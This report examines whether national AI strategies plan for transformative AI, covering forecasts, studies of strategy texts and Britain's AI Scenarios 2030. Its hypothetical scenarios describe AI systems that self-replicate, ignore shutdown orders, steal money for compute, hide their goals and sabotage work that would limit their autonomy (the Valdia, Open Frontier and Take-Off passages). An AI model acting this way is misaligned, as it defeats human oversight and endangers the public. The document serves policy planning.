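# Whether government AI strategies plan for transformative AI

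## What would it mean for an AI strategy to plan for transformative AI?

A national AI strategy is a government's published statement of its aims for artificial intelligence (AI) and how it will pursue them. More than 60 countries have published one since Canada did in 2017, as have regional bodies such as the African Union. Officials in a ministry for science, industry or digital affairs usually write the strategy, though in some countries the head of government's office takes the lead. Most strategies cover research funding, training for students and workers, access to computing power, help for firms and public services that want to adopt AI, and some ethical principles, but the emphasis on each varies a good deal. The United States' AI Action Plan of July 2025 has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General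 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*).

A strategy sets a direction but does not bind anyone. A law, such as the European Union's AI Act, creates duties that regulators and courts can enforce. A risk register is an official list of national risks, usually ranked by likelihood and impact. It shows ministers which risks to worry about, but not what to do about them. An emergency plan sets out who will do what once something has gone wrong.

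Governments spread these plans across different documents, so a plan's absence from an AI strategy is weak evidence on its own that the plan doesn't exist. A government might keep its plan for mass unemployment in the labour ministry and its plan for a runaway AI system in the civil defence agency. Some plans may be secret. The fair test is whether a plan appears anywhere in the strategy or related public documents.

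### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Transformative AI is AI that would affect the economy and society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. The definition doesn't specify what kind of system would have this effect. Sarma and colleagues trace the definition to the writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, who proposed a version in 2016. Forecasters often quantify it, for example as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

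Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the ability to match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. Both official and unofficial definitions vary. OpenAI's charter describes systems that can do "most economically valuable work", while some researchers require AI to match the best human professionals. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used a set of tests from human psychology to score the models GPT-4 and GPT-5 at 27% and 57% of the way to AGI. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

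The choice among these terms can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For "full automation of labour", the median date for a 50% chance was 2116. A forecast year is therefore of little use to a minister who doesn't know which question the experts answered.

### Three dates that people confuse

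Some of that 69-year gap exists because people are predicting different events. In a report for the research organisation RAND, largely drafted by language models and then checked by staff, Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. First, a capability exists, most likely inside the company that built the system. Later, people build it into widely used products and ways of working. Finally, it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

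It is an open question how far apart the dates will fall. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable systems might shorten the gaps further by helping with their own deployment.

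Separating the dates matters to planners because different dangers start on different dates. A system that can help an attacker break into a power grid is dangerous from the day it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. Job losses come only after deployment, so a labour ministry should get some warning. A government that watches only economic statistics may respond to unemployment in time but respond far too late to dangers that don't depend on deployment.

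### Three contingencies and a success

Three contingencies matter most. The first is rapid gains in capability, where AI improves faster than governments can revise their assessments and rules. In the extreme case, AI systems do most of the research that produces the next AI systems, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. A mild case has already affected governments' scientific advisers. Writing of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025) finished on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were strong enough for the chair, Yoshua Bengio, to add a note on what had changed. Two updates followed in 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up.

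The other two are labour displacement, in which AI replaces workers faster than new work appears for them, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues gave each a section of its own. Thirty governments, including those of the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India, nominated members of the report's advisory panel, as did the United Nations, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The report does not represent those governments' views or recommend policies, but none of them can claim to be unaware of these problems.

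The fourth future to prepare for is the success scenario, in which AI becomes as capable as its builders intend, stays under control, and comes into wide use. This case probably needs a plan too, because success can include labour displacement. If machines do most paid work, somebody has to decide who owns the proceeds and how a state that depends on income tax will replace that revenue.

### The five parts of a contingency plan

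A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future. Planners use it to test their plans, and they do not offer it as a prediction. A contingency plan contains a scenario and four further things:

1. a scenario, specific enough that people could recognise it if it began;
2. a trigger, meaning an observable event or measurement that sets the plan in motion;
3. a responsible body, by name;
4. actions, with the legal powers and the money to carry them out;
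5. a date on which somebody will exercise or review the plan.

None of this requires agreement on how likely the scenario is. Sarma and colleagues compare it to defence planning, where officials argue about the odds of a given war and prepare for it anyway. Their examples of triggers include AI systems being able to complete several-week software projects on their own, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

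The second trigger shows how the parts depend on one another, because only the companies hold the figures. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had unusually close access to the AI company Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It explained that the material could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable commercial worry. A government that adopted the 50% trigger would still need a legal right to see such figures, or it could not tell whether the trigger had been met.

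Exercises also matter because they can reveal disagreements before an emergency. In wargames held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. If people don't settle these questions beforehand, they will presumably argue about them during the emergency.

An invented country, Valdia, can illustrate the difference between mentioning transformative AI and planning for it. Valdia's eighty-page AI strategy mentions the subject in one sentence on page 61, which concedes that advanced systems "may pose risks, including loss of human control" and promises that the government will monitor developments. Critics complain, and a year later the government publishes a scenario, much as the British government has done. In Valdia's scenario, an AI agent at a cloud company copies itself to servers in four countries, keeps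 running after its operator orders it to stop, and starts buying computing time with stolen money. The scenario is vivid and technically careful, and officials discuss it at two workshops.

A government can describe a danger well in its AI strategy and still have no plan for it. In the hypothetical country of Valdia, when the danger occurs, the duty officer at the cyber agency does not know whether the telecoms regulator or the interior ministry is in charge. Neither has the legal power to order a data centre to disconnect a customer. The treasury has set aside no money for the response, and nobody has rehearsed a call with the other three countries.

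The missing plan would have had five parts: a trigger, an agency in charge, legal authority, funding and regular practice. For example, if two cloud companies confirm that an agent has ignored a shutdown order for six hours, the cyber agency takes charge. It orders disconnection under a named section of a named act, draws on a fund of a stated size, and practises the response every March. Such a plan could still be a bad one, since the agency might need to step in after one hour instead of six. But a reader can check from public documents whether the five parts are there, and most claims about a country's "readiness" for AI are much harder to check.

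### What AI can do in late 2026, and how soon more may follow

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Faster coding does not always produce more finished software, though. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's news log *The Wire* (2026) summarised a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which human review became a bottleneck and absorbed the gains from coding agents.

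AI systems' research abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running finished models. METR found something similar when it widened its tests to include work that calls for judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

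Forecasters disagree about the next step by more than twenty years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the fast end. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

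Their biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in the most aggressive of their earlier models, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4%.

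The slower forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey conducted in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, said 2047.

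Part of the disagreement arises because the AI Futures Project is forecasting when a capability will arrive, while the panel had to imagine a product on sale at a tolerable price and accepted as AGI by a majority of their colleagues. That can hardly explain a gap of two decades, though, and the panel has recently tended to underestimate progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, though AI experts also underestimated it.

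The fast forecast also has weaknesses. It relies on one assessment of one company, much of the evidence is not public, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly unsure how to interpret the evidence they had. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible errors. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with the figures OpenAI and Google report for internal tasks. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If real work is that much messier than benchmarks, 2027 looks early.

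A government can start planning without settling this, because even the slower forecast is reason enough. That forecast gives an 80% chance that AGI comes this century and, if it does, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Together these make about a one in five chance within thirteen years, though the estimate is rough because it multiplies the medians of two separate answers. Governments build walls against floods that have a 1% chance of happening in any given year, or about 12% over the same period.

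## How many AI strategies mention transformative AI at all?

Nobody appears to have counted how many national AI strategies mention AGI, superintelligence or transformative AI. Researchers have compared the texts of strategies several times, but mostly to study other topics, such as ethics, research funding or data policy. At least one, Britain's 2021 strategy, mentions AGI by name. The total is probably small, though the evidence for that is weaker than it first appears.

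Much of the evidence comes from one working paper, *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (2025). Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues examined official AI documents from the EU and eleven countries (Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States) and concluded that none of the documents addresses AGI.

### How the eleven-country study looked for AGI

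Koundouri and colleagues read the documents and summarised how each country handles matters such as risk, auditing and public participation. They also counted ten keywords and gave each as a share of the document's total words: risk, trustworthiness, privacy, reliability, intellectual property, safe, secure, liability, explainable and ethic. AGI was not on the list, so the finding on AGI must come from the reading, and they do not describe how they searched. But searching an electronic document for a term takes seconds, so they are probably right about whether the term itself appears.

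The paper's abstract states that the documents do not address AGI, while its conclusion states that the term does not appear in the laws examined. A government could address AGI without using the term, for instance by regulating very capable general-purpose systems. The paper acknowledges that AGI has no consistent working definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a policy deals with it.

Their choice of documents is a bigger problem, because only some are strategies. For the United States they used two memoranda from April 2025 in which the White House budget office instructs federal agencies on using and buying AI. For China they used rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and weather services, but left out the 2017 national AI development plan. For India they included the 2018 strategy, but also the Information Technology Act of 2000, which is too old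 to be expected to mention AGI.

The keyword counts have the same problem of mixing different kinds of documents. All of China's percentages are multiples of about 0.046, which is what one, two or three occurrences would give in a text of roughly 2,150 words, so the Chinese figures seem to come from a single short regulation. Russia is missing from the counts. "Risk" accounts for one word in 113 of the Australian documents and only one in about 1,900 of Norway's. This difference may reflect the type of document rather than national attitudes, since the Australian documents are largely proposals for safety guardrails and the Norwegian one is a general strategy.

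Koundouri and colleagues suggest two reasons why AGI is not mentioned. Lawmakers may believe that existing laws will be enough, or they may think that special laws can wait until somebody has built AGI. For part of the sample, a better explanation is that an official writing procurement rules has no reason to mention AGI. Koundouri and colleagues are still hopeful, because the number of academic papers on AI law is growing faster than the number on AGI, but this is little reassurance when more papers do not give any ministry a plan.

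### Britain's sentence about AGI

Koundouri and colleagues based their British result on the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 and a bill before the House of Lords, but an earlier document would have changed it. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, the British government wrote that it "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes this would mean for the country and the world. "Non-aligned" means the system's goals differ from what people want.

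The sentence is remarkable for its date, but it only states a concern, with no trigger, responsible body, legal power, budget or review date. Someone counting mentions would mark Britain "yes" in 2021 and, if Koundouri and colleagues read the later documents correctly, "no" in 2025. Neither mark would reliably indicate how well prepared Britain was that year.

### What the larger studies looked for

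Other researchers have covered more strategies. Antoine and Chalmers's *How countries write their AI futures* scored the newest strategies of 56 countries. A George Mason University team applied machine learning to the plans of 54 countries for a 2023 report, which the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, has summarised. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* compared governments' stated goals with other evidence about each country. Bendob's *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (2026), written for the Arab Monetary Fund, measured how prominent certain policy terms are in eleven Arab strategies.

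| Study | Texts | What the researchers looked for | Closest match to the three contingencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koundouri and colleagues | Laws, bills, memoranda and strategies from 11 countries, the EU and international bodies | Ten keywords | "Risk" and "safe" |
| Antoine and Chalmers | Newest strategies of 56 countries | Ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce, climate | Workforce |
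| George Mason University | National plans of 54 countries, plus other policy documents | No themes set in advance | None among the main topics |
| Brookings | 34 national plans | Research, data, algorithmic ethics, governance, public services | Governance |
| Bendob | 11 Arab AI or digital strategies | A fixed list of terms in four groups | "Job displacement" |

None of these researchers set up a category for scenarios, contingency plans or loss of control. They usually include jobs in a broader category. Antoine and Chalmers, for example, could give a strategy a high workforce score for its programming courses even if it never mentioned unemployment.

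The George Mason team had the best chance of finding something unexpected, because they did not choose their themes beforehand. Their algorithm identified groups of words that tend to occur together and treated each document as a mixture of these groups, which people then interpreted as topics. Transportation, education, data ethics and regulation stood out. If many governments had devoted whole chapters to AGI, it would probably have emerged as a topic too, but a single passage like Britain's would have had little effect on the results.

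The same team noticed that many governments present AI as revolutionary and unprecedented, usually without explaining how it differs from the printing press or electricity. Because this language is common in strategies, counting words like "revolutionary" as mentions of transformative AI would make governments look much better prepared than they are.

Antoine and Chalmers avoided one weakness of keyword counts by scoring the text as a whole, so two strategies can come out alike even if they use different words. The same approach could detect a discussion of AGI under another name, but nobody has yet used it for that. Antoine and Chalmers used it to map countries' priorities, and some of the resulting groups were unexpected. The United States was grouped with Australia, Britain and Bangladesh; China with India, Japan and Singapore; and South Korea and Canada with Germany and Saudi Arabia.

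Antoine and Chalmers also had to choose between documents. For the United States they used the AI Action Plan of 2025, and they note that using the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 instead would have put the country elsewhere on the map. Their sample is also incomplete. More than 70 countries have published strategies since 2016, according to Arab News' *AI’s shadow global governance*, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes particular momentum among lower-income countries.

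Analysts at Brookings asked whether to believe what governments write in their AI plans. They compared a national plan to a used-car advertisement in which the seller calls the car reliable but refuses to offer a warranty. The refusal is more informative than the claim. When governments promised to use AI to improve public services, the analysts often found little in the country's circumstances to support the promise. A follow-up by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, rated plans high, medium or low on six attributes, including data management and capacity development.

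The George Mason team similarly calls many national plans "performative", meaning that governments write them partly for an international audience. A government might therefore include a serious sentence about AGI to look responsible, or leave one out to avoid frightening investors, regardless of what its officials are doing in private.

### The Arab and African Union strategies

Bendob's review is the most detailed study of the texts of the Arab strategies. It covers six Gulf states (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman) and five other Arab countries (Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Algeria and Lebanon). The Algerian, Lebanese and Moroccan documents are general digital strategies.

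Bendob used a standard measure called TF-IDF. It multiplies a term's share of the words in one document by the logarithm of the ratio of all documents in the collection to those that contain the term. With eleven strategies and natural logarithms, this second factor is about 2.4 for a term that occurs in only one strategy and zero for a term that occurs in all of them. If just one Arab government had written about AGI at length, the term would have stood out.

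But Bendob only measured terms from a prepared list, built around the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index. The list includes "job displacement", "reskilling" and "safety standards", but not AGI, scenarios or loss of control. Bendob opens the study by describing transformative AI as the start of a new and more powerful industrial revolution, but the index does not cover it.

Among the terms that Bendob did measure, those about digital infrastructure were much more prominent than those about workers and their skills. In almost all areas, the better prepared a country was, the less its strategy emphasised that area, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.83. Bendob interprets this as complacency, but it may also be that a rich Gulf state with good networks has no reason to write about them at length. Either way, emphasis in these eleven strategies was a misleading sign of preparedness,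 and there is no obvious reason to expect it to be a better one for AGI.

The only figures for the African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2024 come from Koundouri and colleagues. "Risk" makes up 0.415% of its words, "ethic" 0.242% and "safe" 0.201%. The researchers describe ethics as the African Union's priority, although by their own count "risk" appears more often. They also conclude that AGI appears nowhere, which presumably covers this strategy too, but in the abstract they make the claim only for the countries and the EU. None of these studies reports a passage on AGI in an Arab or African Union strategy, but Bendob did not search the Arab strategies for one.

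### Scenarios in strategies, on a generous count

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) checked strategies for eight planning methods used in foresight, the systematic study of possible futures. It found expert panels in 80% of strategies, horizon scanning (an organised search for early signs of change) in 65%, scenario development in 55%, and Delphi studies in 25%. In a Delphi study, experts answer several rounds of questions and revise their answers after seeing the group's.

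The 55% is weaker evidence that governments plan with scenarios than it first appears, because Azin and Zandhessami also counted implicit uses, where officials used a technique without naming it. A page imagining a hospital in 2030 might count. They also did not record what the scenarios were about, so the scenarios could all describe futures in which AI modestly improves services such as farming and tax collection.

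The paper found a strong link between technology roadmaps and research funding, but only a weak one between participatory foresight, such as public workshops, and regulation. This suggests that governments used foresight more to decide which research to support than to prepare for problems.

The sample is also old. The study describes it as "15-20" strategies from 2017 to 2025, but the latest of the twenty it lists is Britain's, from September 2021. The percentages therefore describe how governments planned before ChatGPT, and the study cannot show whether officials have used scenarios more since then.

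### Newer counts, and the difference between a mention and a plan

The closest thing to a new count in 2026 is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which covers more than just strategies. As of 23 March 2026, it used language models to sort more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents by the risks they cover. In an earlier version, security vulnerabilities, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency were among the most common subjects. The concentration of power, dangers from several AI systems interacting, and the devaluation of human effort (which is related to job loss but not the same) were among the rarest.

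These results are weak evidence about the world's strategies, because most of the documents are American and many are only proposals. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that its models tend to mark a risk as covered when a document merely contains governance language. If so, the rare subjects may be even rarer than they appear. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes the pilot, which compared five language models with six human reviewers on just six documents.

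Counting mentions of "AGI" can understate or overstate how much governments plan for it. Koundouri and colleagues did not find the term in the EU's AI Act, but the Act places duties on makers of general-purpose AI models, and those duties would very likely apply to a company that built AGI. A labour ministry could also prepare for mass unemployment without naming its cause. Britain's 2021 strategy uses the term, but the sentence that contains it includes no plan. Translation is another source of error, because the George Mason team relied partly on Google Translate, which may not render a Korean or Arabic phrase for human-level AI as "AGI".

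A better count would start from each country's current strategy in its original language. Researchers would search for related terms, including strong AI, human-level AI, superintelligence and loss of control, then check each passage they found for a trigger, a responsible body and the other parts of a plan. This is manageable with 70-odd documents, but no published study seems to have done it.

In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) tried something close to the second step on a different set of texts. Franklin scored 21 laws, declarations and company safety frameworks on 29 risks, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a mention only, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. After grouping the risks into eight areas, Franklin found no mention in 58% of cases, a mention without provisions in 30%, provisions without enforcement in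 10% and provisions with enforcement in 2%. The figures are only indicative, because one person chose the texts and the scoring rules, and few of the texts are national strategies. Still, they show how much a simple count of mentions could overstate coverage. Such a count would treat about 42% of the cases as covered, although fewer than a third of those contain any provisions.

Economic risks scored lowest, averaging 0.30, and arrangements for coordinating countries' responses to an AI emergency scored close to zero. Keeping AI aligned and under control scored highest, though at 1.04 it was barely above a mention. Franklin explains this by arguing that attention goes to risks that institutions already have tools for. AI companies already run safety tests, so writing a rule about them is fairly easy. A response to large job losses would need labour ministries, schools and welfare agencies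 to act together, and no existing institution is responsible for coordinating them.

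## What do the British government's AI scenarios describe, and how are they used?

The British government wrote a single sentence about AGI in 2021, but it has since published a far longer treatment, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The report describes five ways AI could develop by the end of the decade. In one, an AI system with hidden goals has gained control of critical systems. Together, the scenarios cover rapid gains in capability, large job losses and loss of control. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote them with the science ministry and the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models. Thirteen government bodies took part in the workshops. A line near the top of the report reads "This is not a statement of policy", and the report describes possible futures but leaves the response to others.

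### How the office built the scenarios

The Government Office for Science's method dates from 2023, when the office had to prepare quickly for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), dated January 2024 but published in April 2025, sets out the method in four steps.

The team first collected 27 open questions about the future of AI and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", which are highly important factors that nobody can predict with confidence. These were capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. For each one, the team drew an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Combining the ends of the five axes gives 32 possible futures.

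Third, the team cut these down by checking each outcome against every outcome on the other axes and rejecting combinations that made no sense together. There are 40 pairs to check, and each occurs in eight of the 32 futures, so rejecting a few pairs removes many futures. Thirteen remained. Experts then voted for the five that they thought made the most varied and interesting set, and the team wrote these up as full narratives, making many of the extremes more moderate. More than 70 experts contributed to the process. Because they voted for variety, a future's absence from the set doesn't show that they thought it unlikely.

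For the 2026 edition, the office kept the method but changed the axes. In response to peer reviewers' comments, it separated labour displacement from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. The six axes are now capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. They allow 64 extreme combinations, but the office describes no new round of elimination or voting. It rewrote the evidence behind each axis and revised the existing scenarios, with further workshops and peer review.

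Each scenario gets a score from 1 to 5 on every axis, relative to the range of plausible outcomes for 2030. A capability score of 1 therefore still means AI substantially better than that of 2026, and an adoption score of 1 still means widespread use. The capability scale also shifted between the 2023 and 2026 versions, with its lowest point moving from AI that responds to a person's prompts under human oversight to AI that automates many digital tasks. In its comparison of the two sets, the office says it lowered one scenario's capability score from 3 to 1, yet AI writes nearly all code in the new version of that scenario.

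### The five futures

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Take-Off's scores in the table, for example, mean that capability is at its maximum (5), few companies and countries have the best systems (2), and those systems escape human control (1). Businesses and public bodies still use AI heavily (4), it mostly replaces workers instead of helping them (5), and countries are racing each other (1).

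In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good data run short. A fall in AI share prices drags on the economy for a while, and job losses stay mostly among junior staff. Open Frontier has the same low capability score, but freely downloadable models have nearly caught up with the best private ones. Anyone, including criminals, can adapt the downloadable models. Operators also sometimes lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources, run many copies of themselves and evade shutdown. The office therefore treats loss of control as possible even at the bottom of its capability scale, without superintelligence.

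Augmented Growth is the new scenario, and the only broadly positive one. AI can do most of what a remote worker can, but people still direct and check it. Unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow at rates last seen in the 2000s. In 2023 the office deliberately left out benign futures because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would need government action, and the scenarios exclude new British policy so that officials can test policies against them. The office added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities, but the earlier objection still applies. The scenario depends on safety standards agreed by the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, and it is hard to see how Britain could join such an agreement without a new policy.

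The other four scenarios are based on ones from the 2023 set. Slow Burn was previously "AI Disappoints", and Open Frontier was "AI Wild West". Transformation Economy developed from "AI Disrupts the Workforce" but has a higher adoption score, because firms could hardly replace workers on a large scale without widespread adoption. Take-Off combines two older scenarios about advanced AI, one of which had been rated fairly safe, with a safety score of 4.

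### Transformation Economy

In this future, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks in 2029 and costs much less than a worker. Some firms use it to produce more, but most automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, often with lower pay and less security. Entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors, and unemployment reaches recession levels.

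In the office's scenario, people who have lost their jobs or taken pay cuts spend less, which cancels almost all of the growth that AI was expected to bring. Two American companies supply the systems that most people use, so a large part of the profit leaves the country. The government collects less tax on wages while paying more in benefits. AI becomes the decisive issue in politics, and there are big protests against it. The office suggests that by 2040 the country may need a new social contract, because the present one is based on people exchanging work for an income.

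In Transformation Economy, the AI mostly does what its operators intend, which is why security scores 4. The scenario would therefore count as a success, even though it puts a large share of office workers out of work.

Transformation Economy also has the same capability score as Augmented Growth, but it leads to mass unemployment, while Augmented Growth leads to a boom. This may be the most useful comparison in the set. The office attributes the difference to how fast firms adopt AI, how much computing power is available, and whether law and custom keep people involved in decisions. In Augmented Growth, about half of businesses have adopted AI, at roughly the pace smartphones spread in the 2010s. In Transformation Economy, most businesses have adopted it, at an unprecedented pace. A government can influence some of these factors, for example through liability rules, so the comparison suggests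 where British policy might make a difference. The office does not say what that policy should be.

### Take-Off

In the Take-Off scenario, AI systems recursively improve themselves, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Decades of scientific advances happen within years. The American government has merged its leading AI companies into a public-private partnership and keeps the best system to itself. The other Five Eyes countries get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. China has nationalised its AI industry and is close behind.

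In this scenario, the leading system acquired goals during training that its developers did not intend and don't know about, including a drive to resist human control. Because of the race with China, they have dismissed safety concerns and given the system control over critical infrastructure. It quietly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each fix seems to work. Its reasoning has become too opaque for anyone to check. People still sign off on major decisions, but most of them barely understand the recommendations they approve. In the most extreme outcome described, the system could threaten human existence.

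In this scenario, economic growth returns to the levels of the post-war boom because the owners of assets spend and invest heavily, but unemployment rises above recession levels. Britain and other middle powers have lost most of their influence.

Take-Off, the office's most extreme scenario, is weak as a stress test because it is slow compared with some current forecasts. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that AI this capable might well arrive before 2028, at least a year earlier than in Take-Off. That forecast came out five months after the scenarios and could well be wrong. But the office wants the scenarios to stretch officials' assumptions, and a minister who used only this set would never have to consider what happens if AI this capable arrives next year.

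The scenarios with heavy adoption also assume that Britain keeps its access to foreign AI models. They therefore leave out the risk that British hospitals and banks come to depend on an American system and then lose access to it.

### How much of a plan is it?

The office supplies the first of the five parts of a contingency plan, and does it well. Its scenarios are specific enough that officials could recognise one if it began to happen.

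The guidance rightly asks departments to work out how they would know which future they were heading for and what they would have to measure, but the office sets no threshold for action. Take-Off shows how hard it would be to set one. If every incident looks isolated and every repair appears to work, a government that waits for a clear failure will wait too long. A safer threshold would probably be based on AI capabilities, or on how much AI research the companies have automated.

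The office also does not say who would take charge if one of the scenarios occurred. Its foresight team offers to help departments use the scenarios, which is different from leading a response. No date was found for an exercise or for the next edition.

The office deliberately leaves actions, legal powers and money out of the scenarios, because an official who wants to know whether a retraining scheme would still work in the Transformation Economy scenario needs a version of that future without the scheme in it. This means someone else has to write the response.

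The office also declines to say how likely any scenario is. A contingency plan doesn't need probabilities, but leaving them out makes it easier for a busy department to prepare only for the scenario that suits it.

The best defence of this approach is that scenarios are a first step. No outside commentator appears to make that case at length, but the Government Office for Science comes close when it calls the set a "common baseline" from which departments should develop their own versions. It lists contingency planning and early warning among the uses. It also suggests an exercise in which officials imagine a sudden shock, such as safety checks that fail because nobody can test a general system in every use, and then ask what would have made them more resilient. The first-step argument is a fair defence of the office, which cannot give orders to the Treasury or the Home Office, but it is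 less convincing for the government as a whole, which has had scenarios of this kind since the winter of 2023–24.

### Have departments changed any plans because of them?

Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in the foreword that departments across government have used the first set of scenarios to stress-test policies. The report adds that the scenarios are in regular demand, but neither statement includes an example of a policy that changed as a result.

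The office describes only one case in detail, from the Department of Health and Social Care. Officials there assumed that advanced AI would exist, instead of treating capability as uncertain. They chose the three scenarios with the most capable AI, extended them further into the future, and asked what each would mean for patients, staff and the care system. They interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, then sorted the anonymised transcripts by theme.

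The starting assumption is bolder than anything a minister has told Parliament in the statements below. But the department used the interviews to improve its scenarios, and the office reports no hospital programme, staffing plan or budget that changed as a result. No public example of such a change was found in any other department. Such changes may exist in unpublished advice to ministers.

The departments listed as attending the workshops include the Treasury, the Ministry of Defence and the transport ministry, but not the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs job centres and pays unemployment benefit. This omission is surprising because the department would be one of the first affected in two of the five scenarios.

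### The Action Plan and what ministers have told Parliament

The government set out its plans for AI in a different document, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. A year later, a minister summarised the plan to the House of Lords as more computing infrastructure, support for start-ups and investment in skills, according to Westminster Brief's record of the exchange, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By February 2026 the government had met 38 of the plan's 50 commitments.

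The plan described a single, attractive future in which AI adds £400 billion to the economy by 2030. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked where the number came from. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, cited a 2023 report that Google had commissioned from the consultancy Public First. His answer, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also gives a newer official estimate of £55–140 billion in 2030, with a central figure of £120 billion. The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, but the new central figure is less than a third of the old one, and Narayan called the new estimates "hugely uncertain". Even the bottom of the new range looks optimistic compared with the Transformation Economy scenario, in which falling demand cancels out nearly all of the growth.

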